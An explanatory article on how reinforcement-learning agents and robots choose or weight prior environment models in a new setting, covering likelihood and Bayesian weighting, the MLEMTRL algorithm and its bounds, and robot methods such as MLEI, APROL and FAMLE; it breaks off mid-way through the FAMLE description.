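# Choosing which prior environment model to trust in a new environment

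## What does it mean to choose an environment model for a new place?

An environment model describes how an agent's surroundings respond to its actions. Engineers build such models into simulators, and agents learn them from experience. A robot in a new place often has several models, from simulators or from places where it worked before, and it has to decide from its first few observations which to plan with, or how far to trust each. Statisticians, control engineers and researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward) have all worked on versions of this problem.

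Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild with Maximum Likelihood-based Model Transfer*, give an example from driving. A company has one agent that drives well in the USA and another that drives well in the UK, and it wants one for India. The task is the same in all three countries, but driver behaviour, traffic rules and signs differ. India and the UK drive on the left, the USA on the right. Collecting Indian data and training a new controller from scratch would be slow and expensive, so the company would like to estimate a model of Indian traffic from the two it already has. The British model would be only partly right, because it has the correct side of the road but may have the wrong gaps between vehicles, or the wrong odds that another driver gives way at a junction. The example is only an illustration, and their experiments ran on small simulated control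 problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

Simulations on real city maps give an idea of the stakes, though they transfer driving behaviour rather than environment models. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) trained a driver to imitate logged traffic in Boston, then ran it in Singapore, where cars keep left. It failed to reach its goal in 57.7% of episodes. A driver trained to imitate Singaporean traffic still failed in about 44.5%, so the change of city doesn't account for all the failures. The cause was easy to see in the opposite direction, where cars trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston. In one episode, two of them collided head-on after 3.6 seconds.

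Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, got a very different result. Their driver practised against copies of itself on US city maps, with randomly varied vehicle handling and rewards, and never trained on roads where traffic keeps left. In Singapore it scored 0.747 for realism, against 0.748 for a driver whose training maps included Singapore. Wu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to follow the local lane layout rather than keep to a fixed side of the road. So some knowledge transfers well enough that nobody has to choose between models from different countries. The choice matters when a local convention is built into the knowledge, as it is in a model that expects oncoming cars on the left.

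### States, actions and models

The usual formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- A state describes the situation at one moment, for instance the positions and speeds of the car and the vehicles around it.
- An action is something the agent can do, such as braking or steering left.
- A transition probability is the chance of a particular next state, given the current state and action.
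- A reward is a number that scores each step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that gives an action or probabilities over actions for each situation. Planning means computing the policy that would yield the most total reward if a given model were true, usually with later rewards counting for less.

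A dynamics model gives the transition probabilities. Eriksson and colleagues assume that the reward is the same everywhere and only the dynamics change. This fits driving fairly well, because a passenger in Delhi also wants to arrive without a crash, but what happens when the car pulls out is different. A source model is a model the agent already has of how an environment behaves, from a simulator or an earlier site. The target environment is the new one in which the agent must act.

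The agent knows its task but must infer which environment it is in from its own history of observations and actions (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). That history is useful even when the agent can see the whole physical state, because past transitions are the evidence about which dynamics govern the environment.

### Likelihood, weight and divergence

The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to the data the agent observed. For a sequence of transitions, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each one.

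Before any data arrive, the agent gives each source model a prior weight that reflects how much it trusts that model. These weights add up to one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the model's likelihood and rescales the results so that they again add up to one. Each result is a posterior weight, the probability that the source model is the true one, assuming that one of them is.

The weights can change quickly. Suppose the British model gives a probability of 0.95 that an oncoming car will pass on the driver's right, the American model gives 0.05, and the agent starts with equal weights. After one car passes on the right, the British model's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and after a second it reaches 0.997. Each such car multiplies the ratio of the British model's weight to the American model's by 19. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the log odds, measured in nats, so each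 car adds about 2.9 nats in favour of the British model.

A weight of 0.997 only compares two models on the events seen so far. The British model could still be poor at predicting what happens at junctions, and the weight can be badly overconfident if neither model is right.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model is from the truth. It is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by using the model in place of the true process. This equals the average of ln(*p*/*q*) over what really happens, where *p* is the true probability of each outcome and *q* is the model's. If 90% of oncoming vehicles in the target pass on the right, the loss is about 0.02 nats per vehicle for the British model and 2.38 for the American one. The difference, about 2.36, is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the British model.

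That rate depends on where the agent goes. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) defines the gap between simulated and real dynamics as a divergence averaged over the states and actions that occur on the real system. The two traffic models make the same predictions in an empty car park, so an hour there would not change the weights.

### The deployment loop

Once in the target environment, the agent goes round a loop:

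1. It observes the current state.
2. It scores each source model by the likelihood of everything it has seen in the target so far.
3. It picks the model with the best score, or combines several by weight.
4. It plans as if the result were true.
5. It takes the action that the plan recommends.
6. It observes what happens, adds this to its data and starts again.

Eriksson and colleagues' algorithm, MLEMTRL, has this form, with weights that make the observed data as likely as possible. It needs starting weights, and any method of this kind needs something similar. On the first pass there is little or no data to score the models on, so the agent plans its first actions almost entirely from what it believed before it arrived, even though their consequences are as real as those of later actions.

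Early predictions in a new environment can be poor, as an experiment with video games shows. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on some games and then had it predict, step by step, what would happen in games it had never seen. Before the model had encountered a given rule of a new game, it correctly predicted 3.7% of the screen cells that the rule changed. Its average over all encounters with each rule was 69.1%. It eventually predicted four in five of the rules reliably, half of those within about 80 encounters. Wrong predictions didn't affect play in this test, because the model was following recordings of human play. In the deployment loop, the prediction determines the action and therefore which data come next, so a bad prediction can put the car in the wrong lane.

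When Uber and the British firm Wayve launched robotaxis in London in September 2026, a human driver sat in the car, ready to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026).

### Where the target can lie

How well the loop can work depends on where the target environment lies relative to the source models. Eriksson and colleagues distinguish three cases and illustrate them with a test problem in which an agent walks forwards or backwards along a chain of positions. At each step, the agent may slip and move the opposite way. The source models have slip probabilities of 1%, 20% and 50%.

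If the real chain slips 20% of the time, the target is one of the sources, and the agent only has to find out which. If the real chain slips 30% of the time, the target lies between the sources. No single source matches it, but an average with two thirds of the weight on the 20% model and one third on the 50% model matches it exactly. If the real chain slips 60% of the time, the target lies outside the sources' range, and no average with non-negative weights will match it.

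A target is realisable if the source models, or whatever mixtures of them the method permits, can represent it exactly. A set of models that does not contain the true process is misspecified. Both terms depend on the method as well as the world. For example, an agent that may average the three models can represent the 30% chain exactly, but an agent that must pick one of them cannot. The 60% chain lies some distance from the nearest permitted average, and Eriksson and colleagues call this distance the realisability gap. More data help the agent find that average but do not reduce the gap.

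The region "between" the source models is narrow because the averaging uses one set of weights for every situation. It cannot take the side of the road from Britain and something else from America. A model with 70% of its weight on the UK and 30% on the USA predicts oncoming cars on the American side nearly a third of the time. India has left-hand traffic but its own driving habits, so it most likely lies outside the region between these two models. For physical robots, the real environment normally lies outside the range covered by the simulators. Aljalbout and colleagues state that there are no perfect simulators, and they list flexing joints, sagging battery voltage and wear among the things simulators leave out or simplify.

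### Choosing, weighting and adapting

One way an agent can use its source models is to choose one and plan with it alone. This is simple, but it gives the agent no protection if the choice is wrong.

The agent can also weight several models, and the weights can mean two different things. In *EPOpt* (2016), a method for training robot policies on a collection of simulators, they express belief. The method assumes that one setting of the physical parameters is correct but the agent does not yet know which, and it uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of simulators under which the observed trajectory was likely. In Eriksson and colleagues' method, the weights are the proportions in which the models are mixed, and the target itself may be a mixture. On the chain that slips 30% of the time, given enough data, the mixing weights settle at two thirds and one third, while Bayes' rule moves nearly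 all the belief onto the 20% model, the nearest of the three by KL divergence.

The agent can also take one model and change it. Onoda and colleagues do this by retraining all of the game model's parameters after every step. Its average accuracy was 69.1% with those updates and 18.4% without them. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) adapts a steering network trained in the USA to left-hand driving. Training on mirrored American footage alone led the network to misread the road. Training on mirrored footage and then on left-hand data worked better, with 15.8% less squared error than training the original American network further on the same left-hand data. Adaptation can produce a model for a target that lies outside all the sources, but it needs more data from the target, which a newly arrived agent lacks.

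### Why not start from nothing?

The alternative is to ignore the source models and learn the new environment from scratch, which has been very slow on physical robots. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) cites a grasping system that needed about 800,000 grasps, collected over two months on 6 to 14 robot arms. A robot stranded in a nuclear plant, or one that has just damaged its knee, has to adapt within minutes or about a dozen trials for the adaptation to be useful.

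Learning on hardware has since become faster. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-legged robot to walk in about an hour. With the simpler of their two algorithms, it walked at 2 to 4 centimetres per second. A leg broke along the way and took ten minutes to repair. The settings of the simpler algorithm came from a search in simulation, so even this was not quite a start from nothing.

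Learning in a new environment can be unsafe as well as slow. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot arm to plug in a USB connector and counted unsafe events, such as using excessive force or entering forbidden areas around a motherboard. A standard learning method that started from 50 successful demonstrations caused about 56 unsafe events per three-hour session. Their method, which hands control to a recovery policy when an action looks risky or unfamiliar, reduced this to 15.

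Robots don't always break while learning. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built a robot that works a game controller, and it learned for weeks without a mechanical failure. But they designed it to survive learning, and its mistakes put no pedestrians at risk. The case for source models is strongest where the hardware is fragile or a mistake can hurt someone.

Unfortunately, those are also the places where a wrong source model does the most damage. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, and that running it on a real robot can then endanger the robot and people nearby. Ranking the options before deployment may not identify the best one. All ten walking policies that Lupu and colleagues moved from simulation to their robot walked in the right direction, but the one that ranked first in simulation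 ranked sixth in reality. The agent therefore has to collect some of the evidence in the target environment, while it is already acting there.

The danger in choosing a prior model is misselection, which means giving most of the weight to a model whose recommended actions are wrong for the target environment. Choosing an inaccurate model is not always misselection, since its errors may not affect what the agent should do. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on when an agent can rely on a choice made from a few observations, and on how much harm a wrong choice does before the data correct it.

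## How does likelihood turn a few observations into a choice?

A robot can compare its source models by adding up how well each one has predicted events so far. Likelihoods multiply from one transition to the next, and the product quickly becomes tiny, so programs add logarithms instead. The score of source model *i* is

log-likelihood of *i* = Σ ln P*ᵢ*(next state | state, action),

where the sum runs over every transition the robot has observed in the target environment. If the outcome is a continuous quantity such as a distance, a probability density takes the place of the probability. The maximum-likelihood choice is the model with the highest score.

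### Hard floor or carpet

Suppose a walking robot has two source models, one for hard floor and one for carpet. A forward step covers 1.0 m on average in the hard-floor model and 0.6 m in the carpet model. Both models have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Under a normal distribution, a step of length *x* costs a model (*x* − mean)²/(2 × 0.2²) nats compared with a step that exactly matches its mean. The difference between the two costs is

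(*x* − 0.6)²/0.08 − (*x* − 1.0)²/0.08 = 10*x* − 8.

Each observed step therefore adds 10*x* − 8 nats to the log odds for hard floor. A step of 0.8 m is halfway between the two means and adds nothing. Here is what three steps would do to a robot that starts with equal weights:

| Observed step | Change in log odds | Total log odds | Weight on hard floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 m | +3.0 | 3.0 | 0.953 |
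| 0.70 m | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.881 |
| 0.95 m | +1.5 | 3.5 | 0.971 |

If the floor is hard, the average step is 1.0 m and adds 2 nats, which is the KL divergence of the carpet model from the truth. Three average steps add 6 nats, which gives odds of about 400 to 1.

The steps in the table gave odds of only 33 to 1 because single steps are noisy. Each step on hard floor adds an average of 2 nats to the log odds, with a standard deviation of 2 nats. After *n* steps, the log odds average 2*n* with a standard deviation of 2√*n*. The wrong model therefore scores higher 16% of the time after one step, 4% of the time after three, and less than 0.1% of the time after ten. Confident errors are rarer, with the weight on carpet exceeding 0.95 after three steps in about one of every 200 trials.

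The number of steps needed depends strongly on the noise level. If the noise were 0.1 m instead of 0.2 m, each step on hard floor would add 8 nats on average, and one step would usually be enough.

### From scores to weights

If the robot does not trust its source models equally at first, Bayes' rule starts from the prior log odds instead of zero. A robot that arrives 95% sure of carpet starts at about −2.9 nats for hard floor. Three average steps on hard floor bring it to about +3.1, or a weight of 0.955 on hard floor. A strong prior can therefore delay the choice by a few observations, but its effect does not grow, while the evidence adds up with every step.

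Researchers still use this update with much larger models. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes an agent for continuous environments that learns a set of neural-network dynamics models and gives them equal weights at the start. After each transition, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to the observed next state and reward.

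If a model assigns probability zero to something that then happens, multiplying by that probability reduces the model's weight to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. A source model should therefore assign some probability to events its builders never saw.

### Models with free parameters

The two floor models are fully specified, but many simulators have settings that the robot does not know, such as friction or the mass of a load. A model of this kind has a different likelihood for each setting. The Bayesian score is then the marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over the settings in proportion to their prior probability:

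*Z* = ∫ P(data | *θ*) *g*(*θ*) d*θ*,

where *θ* stands for the unknown settings and *g* is their prior density. The posterior weight of the whole model is proportional to its prior weight times *Z*. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, known as the Bayes factor, is the factor by which the data change the odds between them.

*Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2020) explains that *Z* equals the best likelihood any setting achieves, multiplied by an "Occam factor" between 0 and 1. This factor is small when the prior spreads over many settings that fit the data badly, so it penalises flexibility without a separate rule.

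Suppose the robot adds a third, flexible model, in which the average step could be anything from 0 to 2 m with equal probability. The three steps in the table average 0.92 m, and when the flexible model's average is set to that value, it fits better than the hard-floor model by 0.26 nats. But the data are compatible with only a small part of the 2 m range, so the Occam factor is about 0.14, which lowers the flexible model's overall log likelihood by 1.93 nats. As a result, the data are about 5 times as probable under the hard-floor model as under the flexible model, and about 6 times as probable under the flexible model as under the carpet model.

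The penalty depends on the prior range, which somebody has to choose. If the engineer had allowed average steps of up to 20 m, the hard-floor model would lead by a factor of 53 on the same data. A common approximation, the Bayesian information criterion, leaves out the prior and subtracts half the logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter. Here that penalty is only 0.55 nats, which would make the hard-floor and flexible models nearly tie. With so few observations, the choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the data. The integral is usually hard to compute, and most of Llorente and colleagues' review is about ways to approximate it.

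### Weighting whole models or mixing their parameters

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls Bayesian weighting of whole models "soft model selection". As data accumulate, the weight ends up on one model, even if its error rate is 19.99% and another's is 20%. In Minka's example, a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three circles. An equal vote among three classifiers, one for each circle, is always right. Bayesian averaging instead moves its weight onto one classifier and becomes less accurate with more data.

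Minka's remedy is to add combinations of the models to the set of hypotheses. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) recommend a related method, stacking, in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*. Stacking chooses the weights of a combination by how well it predicts data left out of the fit.

The robot could do something similar by mixing the parameters of its floor models. If *w* is the weight on hard floor, the average step in the mixed model is 0.6 + 0.4*w* metres. A thin rug on which steps average 0.9 metres corresponds to *w* = 0.75, and with enough data the robot would find that value. If it weighted whole models instead, the weight would end up on hard floor.

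Mixing parameters also differs from mixing predictions. If the robot predicts that the floor is hard with probability 0.75 and carpeted with probability 0.25, its average predicted step is again 0.9 m, but the standard deviation is 0.26 m rather than 0.2 m. In problems with a finite list of states, the parameters are the transition probabilities, so mixing them is the same as mixing predictions for a single transition.

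The extra freedom makes the estimate noisier. Ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, the best-fitting *w* has a standard error of about 0.5/√*n*, which is 0.29 after three steps. On a truly hard floor, the robot would underestimate its step length about half the time, because any average below 1.0 m gives carpet some weight. Whole-model weighting would usually have identified the right floor after three steps. It is therefore better when the robot has good reason to think one of its models is right, while mixing is better when the true floor may be somewhere between them. Neither method can represent a polished floor on which steps average 1.2 m.

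### How MLEMTRL works

MLEMTRL (maximum likelihood estimation for model-based transfer reinforcement learning), an algorithm from Eriksson and colleagues, applies parameter mixing to complete dynamics models. Eriksson and colleagues call the problem finite and realisable if the target is one of the sources. The agent can then pick the source with the highest log-likelihood. Otherwise it has to search over all weighted averages of the sources, a set known as the convex hull. The problem is called infinite and realisable if the target lies inside the hull, and infinite and non-realisable if it lies outside.

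MLEMTRL searches the hull. At each time step, it chooses weights *w*₁ to *wₘ* for its *m* source models by solving

maximise ln P(data | Σ *wᵢμᵢ*), with every *wᵢ* ≥ 0 and Σ *wᵢ* = 1,

where *μᵢ* stands for the parameters of source *i*. The paper prints "min" instead of "max" here. Taken literally, this would select the mixture that explains the data worst, and it contradicts the paper's own earlier definitions, which maximise. Putting a minus sign in front of the log-likelihood would also fix it. The 2024 conference version still prints "min", and its theorem defines the best mixture as the one that maximises the negative log-likelihood, which is also backwards.

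An off-the-shelf optimiser called SLSQP searches for new weights, starting from the previous ones. It repeatedly replaces the problem with a simpler quadratic one and takes a step that respects the constraints on the weights.

The form of the likelihood depends on the problem. In a tabular problem, which has finite lists of states and actions, the agent counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. Apart from terms that do not depend on the weights, the log-likelihood is

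Σ (number of times *s*, *a* led to *s*′) × ln P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*).

The mixture's probabilities are linear in the weights, so this function is concave and has no lower peaks where the optimiser could get stuck. A source that gave an observed event zero probability can still keep some weight if another source in the mixture gave that event a positive probability.

For continuous states, MLEMTRL uses a linear-Gaussian likelihood. The model predicts an average next state that is linear in the current state and action, and it treats the error **v** as normally distributed with covariance matrix **S**. Each transition then contributes

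−½ **v**ᵀ**S**⁻¹**v** − ½ ln|**S**| − (*d*/2) ln 2π,

where *d* is the number of state variables. The robot's step is the one-dimensional case, with **v** equal to the observed step minus 1.0 m or 0.6 m and **S** equal to 0.04 m².

### Planning with the estimate

For tabular problems, MLEMTRL plans by value iteration, which repeatedly applies the update

*V*(*s*) ← max over *a* of Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*, *a*) + *γV*(*s*′)]

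until the values stop changing. *V*(*s*) is the expected total reward from state *s*, *R* is the immediate reward, and *γ* is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent then takes the action that achieves the maximum.

For continuous problems, Eriksson and colleagues use the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard control engineering problem with linear dynamics and a cost that is quadratic in the state **s** and the action **a**. The solution is a rule of the form **a** = −**Ks**, where the matrix **K** comes from solving the Riccati equation for the estimated dynamics and the costs. According to *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), noise in such a system raises the cost of even the best controller but does not change which actions it should choose. The planner therefore needs only the average dynamics, and an error in estimating them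 directly affects **K**.

The agent learns about the target only from the transitions its current plan happens to produce. The algorithm does not make the agent choose actions to find out which sources are right.

### What the experiments found

Eriksson and colleagues tested the method on small simulated problems. In Chain, the agent walks along a row of positions with a chance of slipping, and the highest reward is at the far end. The two LQR tasks come from *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), a collection of simulated control problems. One has two masses joined in series with a motor on one of them, and the other has six masses and two motors. In both, the controller has to bring the masses to the centre, and the joints' stiffness varies from task to task. CartPole, the pole-balancing problem, varies in gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, and the pole's length.

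The main comparison averaged reward over ten new target tasks in each setting, for 100,000 time steps. One baseline was PSRL, which starts without source models, samples a possible model from its current probability distribution over models, and plans with it. The other baselines were versions of two widely used algorithms, PPO on Chain and SAC on the LQR tasks, trained across several tasks with or without data from the target.

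On Chain, MLEMTRL learned faster than PSRL whether or not the target was realisable, but the PPO versions also did very well. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the PPO versions did well partly because they carried over knowledge of both the rewards and the dynamics, while MLEMTRL and PSRL had to learn both. They give slip probabilities of 0 to 0.5 for the targets and 0.01 to 0.5 for the sources. Only targets with slip probabilities below 0.01 would fall outside the sources' range, so it is unclear how severe the non-realisable test on Chain was.

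On the two LQR tasks, MLEMTRL learned clearly faster than all its competitors and in some cases reached a better final result. The comparison with PSRL is more informative than the comparison with the SAC versions, because PSRL used the same kind of planner and differed mainly in having no source models. The SAC versions ran with default settings and had to learn a controller without built-in knowledge that the problem was linear and quadratic.

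The CartPole experiment examined what happens as the target differs more from the sources. It plotted regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy for the target, against the KL divergence between the target and the best available mixture. Large regrets occurred where the divergence was large. The plot omits all runs with zero regret, so it cannot show how often a dissimilar model did no harm.

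Another test used 100 targets at six levels of divergence. When the target was inside the convex hull, the agent identified it quickly and reached zero regret sooner than an agent learning from scratch. Eriksson and colleagues attribute the speed partly to the nearly deterministic environment. This fits the floor example, where halving the noise quadrupled the evidence per step. When the target was outside the hull, the agent still learned faster than one starting from scratch, but its final performance worsened as divergence grew and was poor at the highest level.

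The conference version adds an extension, Meta-MLEMTRL, for targets outside the hull. Alongside the mixture, it keeps an empirical model built from the transition frequencies observed in the target. At each step it picks one of the two at random, with probabilities proportional to prior weight times likelihood. In tests on Chain with prior weights on the mixture from 0.01 to 0.99, performance was stable in the long run, and higher weights gave more reward, especially in the non-realisable setting.

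The empirical model is fitted to the same data used to score it, so its likelihood is never lower than the mixture's. If a state and action have occurred together once, the empirical model gives the observed outcome probability 1. A marginal likelihood would penalise this flexibility, but Meta-MLEMTRL uses the maximised likelihood and relies on the prior to offset the empirical model's advantage. A prior weight of 0.99 on the mixture favours it by only 4.6 nats.

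### Testing the performance bound

Eriksson and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the method can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss compared with the best policy for the target is at most

3(estimation error + realisability gap)/(1 − *γ*)².

The estimation error is the distance from the best mixture to the agent's estimated mixture, and unlike the realisability gap, it shrinks with more data. Both are L1 distances, which add up the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities for each possible next state.

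The bound correctly falls as the total error falls, but it is often too loose to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that earned the maximum reward at every step would collect 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so no policy can lose more than 10. Yet a total error of 0.1 gives a bound of 30. The bound is informative only when the total error is below (1 − *γ*)/3, which is 0.033 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.0033 for 0.99. On Chain, an error of 0.033 means the source's slip probability is within 1.7 percentage points of the real one. If the real chain slips 60% of the time and the best source slips 50% of the time, the error is 0.2 and the bound is 60 for a discount factor of 0.9.

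Part of the slack is avoidable. The proof by Eriksson and colleagues uses two lemmas from Even-Dar and Mansour's *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, which measures the error separately for each state and action. One of those lemmas already limits the loss from using the wrong model's best policy, with a 2 where Eriksson and colleagues have a 3. Their proof adds an unnecessary second term.

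Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found a larger source of slack. The usual proofs add the same amount of misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. Their bound on the error in one policy's value is exact in the worst case. In their example, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever in the true environment, but the model gives it some chance of moving to a state with no reward. If the total error in the transition probabilities is 0.1, that chance is 5% per step, and the model predicts a value of 6.9 instead of 10. Twice the bound on the value error is a bound on the loss from planning with the wrong model.

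For a discount factor of 0.9, where the largest possible loss is 10, the bounds compare as follows:

| Total error | Eriksson and colleagues | Even-Dar and Mansour | Lobel and Parr, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 20 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 40 | 9.5 |

Even the best of these worst-case limits allows a loss of more than half the achievable reward when the total error is 0.1, though a typical loss may be far smaller.

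The proof has another gap. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood finds the mixture closest to the target in KL divergence, but the proof treats this mixture as the closest in L1 distance. A different mixture may be closer in L1 distance.

The theory is also weakest for an agent that has just arrived. For tabular problems, Eriksson and colleagues give a formula for how the estimation error shrinks with data. In a problem with five states, the formula requires about 14,400 visits to a single state-action pair to bring that pair's error below 0.033 with 99% confidence. But it applies to a model estimated freely from the target's own transition frequencies. An agent mixing three sources has only two weights to estimate and should need far less data, though the paper doesn't measure this advantage.

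The bound assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so it does not cover the two LQR tasks, where MLEMTRL had its clearest advantage. Those tasks have unbounded rewards, which is why *DeepMind Control Suite* leaves them out of its benchmark set.

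## How have robots chosen among prior models, and how well has it worked?

Eriksson and colleagues tested MLEMTRL only in simulation. A group at Inria, the French computer science institute, has tested similar methods on physical robots, mostly legged ones that have lost the use of a leg or met unfamiliar ground. Between 2017 and 2020 the group published three methods, called MLEI, APROL and FAMLE. Each prepares many of what the group calls "priors" in simulation, where mistakes do no damage, and then uses a small amount of real data to choose among them. In MLEI the priors are predictions of how well each way of walking will work, in APROL they are predictions of where each movement will take the robot, and in FAMLE they are dynamics models.

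### MLEI: likelihood times promise

*Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Prior Selection for Data-Efficient Direct Policy Search* (Pautrat, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2017) introduced Most Likely Expected Improvement (MLEI). MLEI treats a whole trial, such as ten seconds of walking, as one observation. A trial with controller settings *x* earns a reward *F*(*x*), such as the distance covered. A prior *P*(*x*) predicts that reward, for instance from a simulated robot with a missing leg.

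A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and gives its own uncertainty, corrects each prior as results come in. Its prediction for new settings is

*μ*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**F** − **P**),

where **F** lists the observed rewards and **P** lists the rewards the prior predicted for the same trials. **K** holds the assumed covariances among the trials, and **k** those between the new settings and each trial. The correction is therefore strongest for settings close to ones the robot has tried.

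Pautrat and colleagues warn against simply picking the prior with the highest likelihood. Early trials are often random, and random gaits (ways of walking) usually fail. If every trial so far has failed, the likeliest prior is one that predicts failure for everything, which doesn't help the robot choose what to try next.

MLEI instead gives each combination of settings and prior the score

expected improvement × likelihood = E[max(0, *f*(*x*) − *M*)] × P(observed rewards | *P*),

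where *M* is the best reward so far and *f*(*x*) is the uncertain reward that the corrected prior predicts. The robot finds the most promising settings under each prior, tries the ones with the highest score, updates all the Gaussian processes and repeats.

Suppose three random gaits have each covered 0.1 m. A pessimistic prior predicts 0.1 m for every gait. An optimistic prior predicts 0.3 m for those three and 1.5 m for a fourth. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the three results are 4.5 times as likely under the pessimistic prior. But the optimistic prior's expected improvement is 1.4 m, against only 0.08 m for the pessimistic one, so its score (likelihood times expected improvement) is about four times as high and the robot tries the fourth gait. If that gait also covers only 0.1 m, the optimistic prior's log-likelihood falls by another 24.5 nats relative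 to the pessimistic prior's, which practically rules it out. The method therefore needs only one trial to reject a prior that is far too optimistic. A failed trial matters little if it wastes ten seconds, but much more if the robot falls down the stairs.

Pautrat and colleagues first tested MLEI on a simulated arm that had to reach a target. The arm had five joints, and each link was 1 m long. MLEI had ten priors to choose from. Nine predicted the rewards for reaching other points, all at least 0.67 m from the target, and the tenth predicted zero everywhere. MLEI brought the arm within 15 cm of the target after 7 to 8 trials. Picking a prior at random for each trial, or using none, did not bring it that close within the 20 trials of the test.

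The next test of MLEI used a six-legged robot. Each prior was a map of thousands of gaits, spread over a grid of 15,625 possible behaviours, and took 24 hours to compute on a 16-core machine. On hard stairs in simulation, MLEI beat a search that used a single map made for those stairs. MLEI had 20 maps to choose from, five of them for the hard stairs, and some maps contained better gaits than others. So part of its advantage came from having more gaits available, rather than from picking a map that matched the stairs.

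On the physical robot, MLEI had 105 maps for different leg conditions and ten trials of ten seconds each. It found better gaits than a search that started from one map of the intact robot. This held both when a rear leg was missing, which some maps covered, and when a rear leg was shortened, which no map covered. Each condition had only five runs.

### APROL: closeness plus an exploration bonus

*Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics* (Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret, 2019) presents APROL, which lets the robot learn on its way to a goal, whereas MLEI works in separate trials. Each of APROL's priors is a repertoire, a table that lists movements, each a few seconds long, with the displacement a simulator predicts for each one under a particular combination of damage and floor.

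The robot repeats these steps:

1. A path planner picks a nearby sub-goal.
2. For each repertoire, a Gaussian process predicts where each movement would really take the robot, given the displacements observed so far.
3. The robot chooses the movement and repertoire that maximise P(sub-goal | movement, data, repertoire) × P(movement) × P(repertoire | data). The middle term can limit the search to movements that should end near the sub-goal.
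4. It makes the movement and records where it ended up.

P(repertoire | data) looks like a posterior weight, but APROL does not get it from Bayes' rule. After each movement, it gives the repertoire in use a closeness score

*ψ* = exp(−*k* × squared distance between predicted and observed displacement),

which is 1 for a perfect prediction. The repertoire's overall score is

average *ψ* + *m*√(ln *n* / *N*),

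where *n* is the number of movements so far, *N* is the number that came from this repertoire, and *m* sets how much the robot explores. Dividing by the sum of all the scores gives the "probability".

The second term is an exploration bonus. With *m* = 0.5, a repertoire with an average closeness of 0.6 over eight movements scores about 0.86, while another with 0.3 from a single movement scores about 1.04. The second therefore gets the higher probability despite its lower average closeness. The bonus is necessary because the robot can score a repertoire only by using it. Without the bonus, a repertoire that did badly once by chance might never be tried again. A full dynamics model doesn't have this problem, because the agent can score it on every transition.

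Averaging also makes APROL slower than Bayes' rule to reject a repertoire. If two repertoires have average closeness of 0.9 and 0.3, the ratio of their scores approaches 3 to 1 as the robot keeps using both, whereas with Bayes' rule the ratio would keep growing.

In simulation, Kaushik and colleagues had a robot arm push a triangular object and a bar to various positions, using repertoires made for other objects. APROL did about as well as a version with one repertoire chosen to closely match the test object, and better than versions with one random repertoire. The results were similar for a simulated six-legged robot with random leg damage and a slippery floor. It had repertoires for 57 of 108 combinations of damage and friction, none of which exactly matched the test conditions. Both comparisons used 40 runs.

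A real six-legged robot with a blocked leg then used APROL to reach a goal while avoiding a wooden box. It succeeded in all eight runs, each within 30 movements. It recovered up to 88% of the intact robot's capability, measured by the time to reach the goal. No other method was tested on the physical robot, so it is unclear how much the choice of repertoire contributed to these results.

### FAMLE: choose a starting point, then change it

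FAMLE is closest to the likelihood methods described earlier, because it chooses among dynamics models. Kaushik, Anne and Mouret (2020) describe it in *Fast Online Adaptation in Robotics through Meta-Learning Embeddings of Simulated Priors*. A neural network predicts the next state from the current state, the action and an embedding *h*, a short list of numbers that represents a situation such as a blocked leg. Each simulated situation has its own embedding, but all share the network's parameters *θ*.

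The training method is a form of meta-learning, which means training a model to learn quickly later. It picks a simulated situation, takes a few gradient steps on data from that situation, and then moves the starting values of *θ* and *h* partway towards the values those steps reached. After many repetitions, a few gradient steps from the starting values are enough to fit any of the training situations.

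On the robot, FAMLE rebuilds its model at regular intervals:

1. It resets *θ* to the meta-trained values.
2. It picks the embedding with the highest average log-likelihood, ln P(next state | state, action, *h*), over a window of recent transitions.
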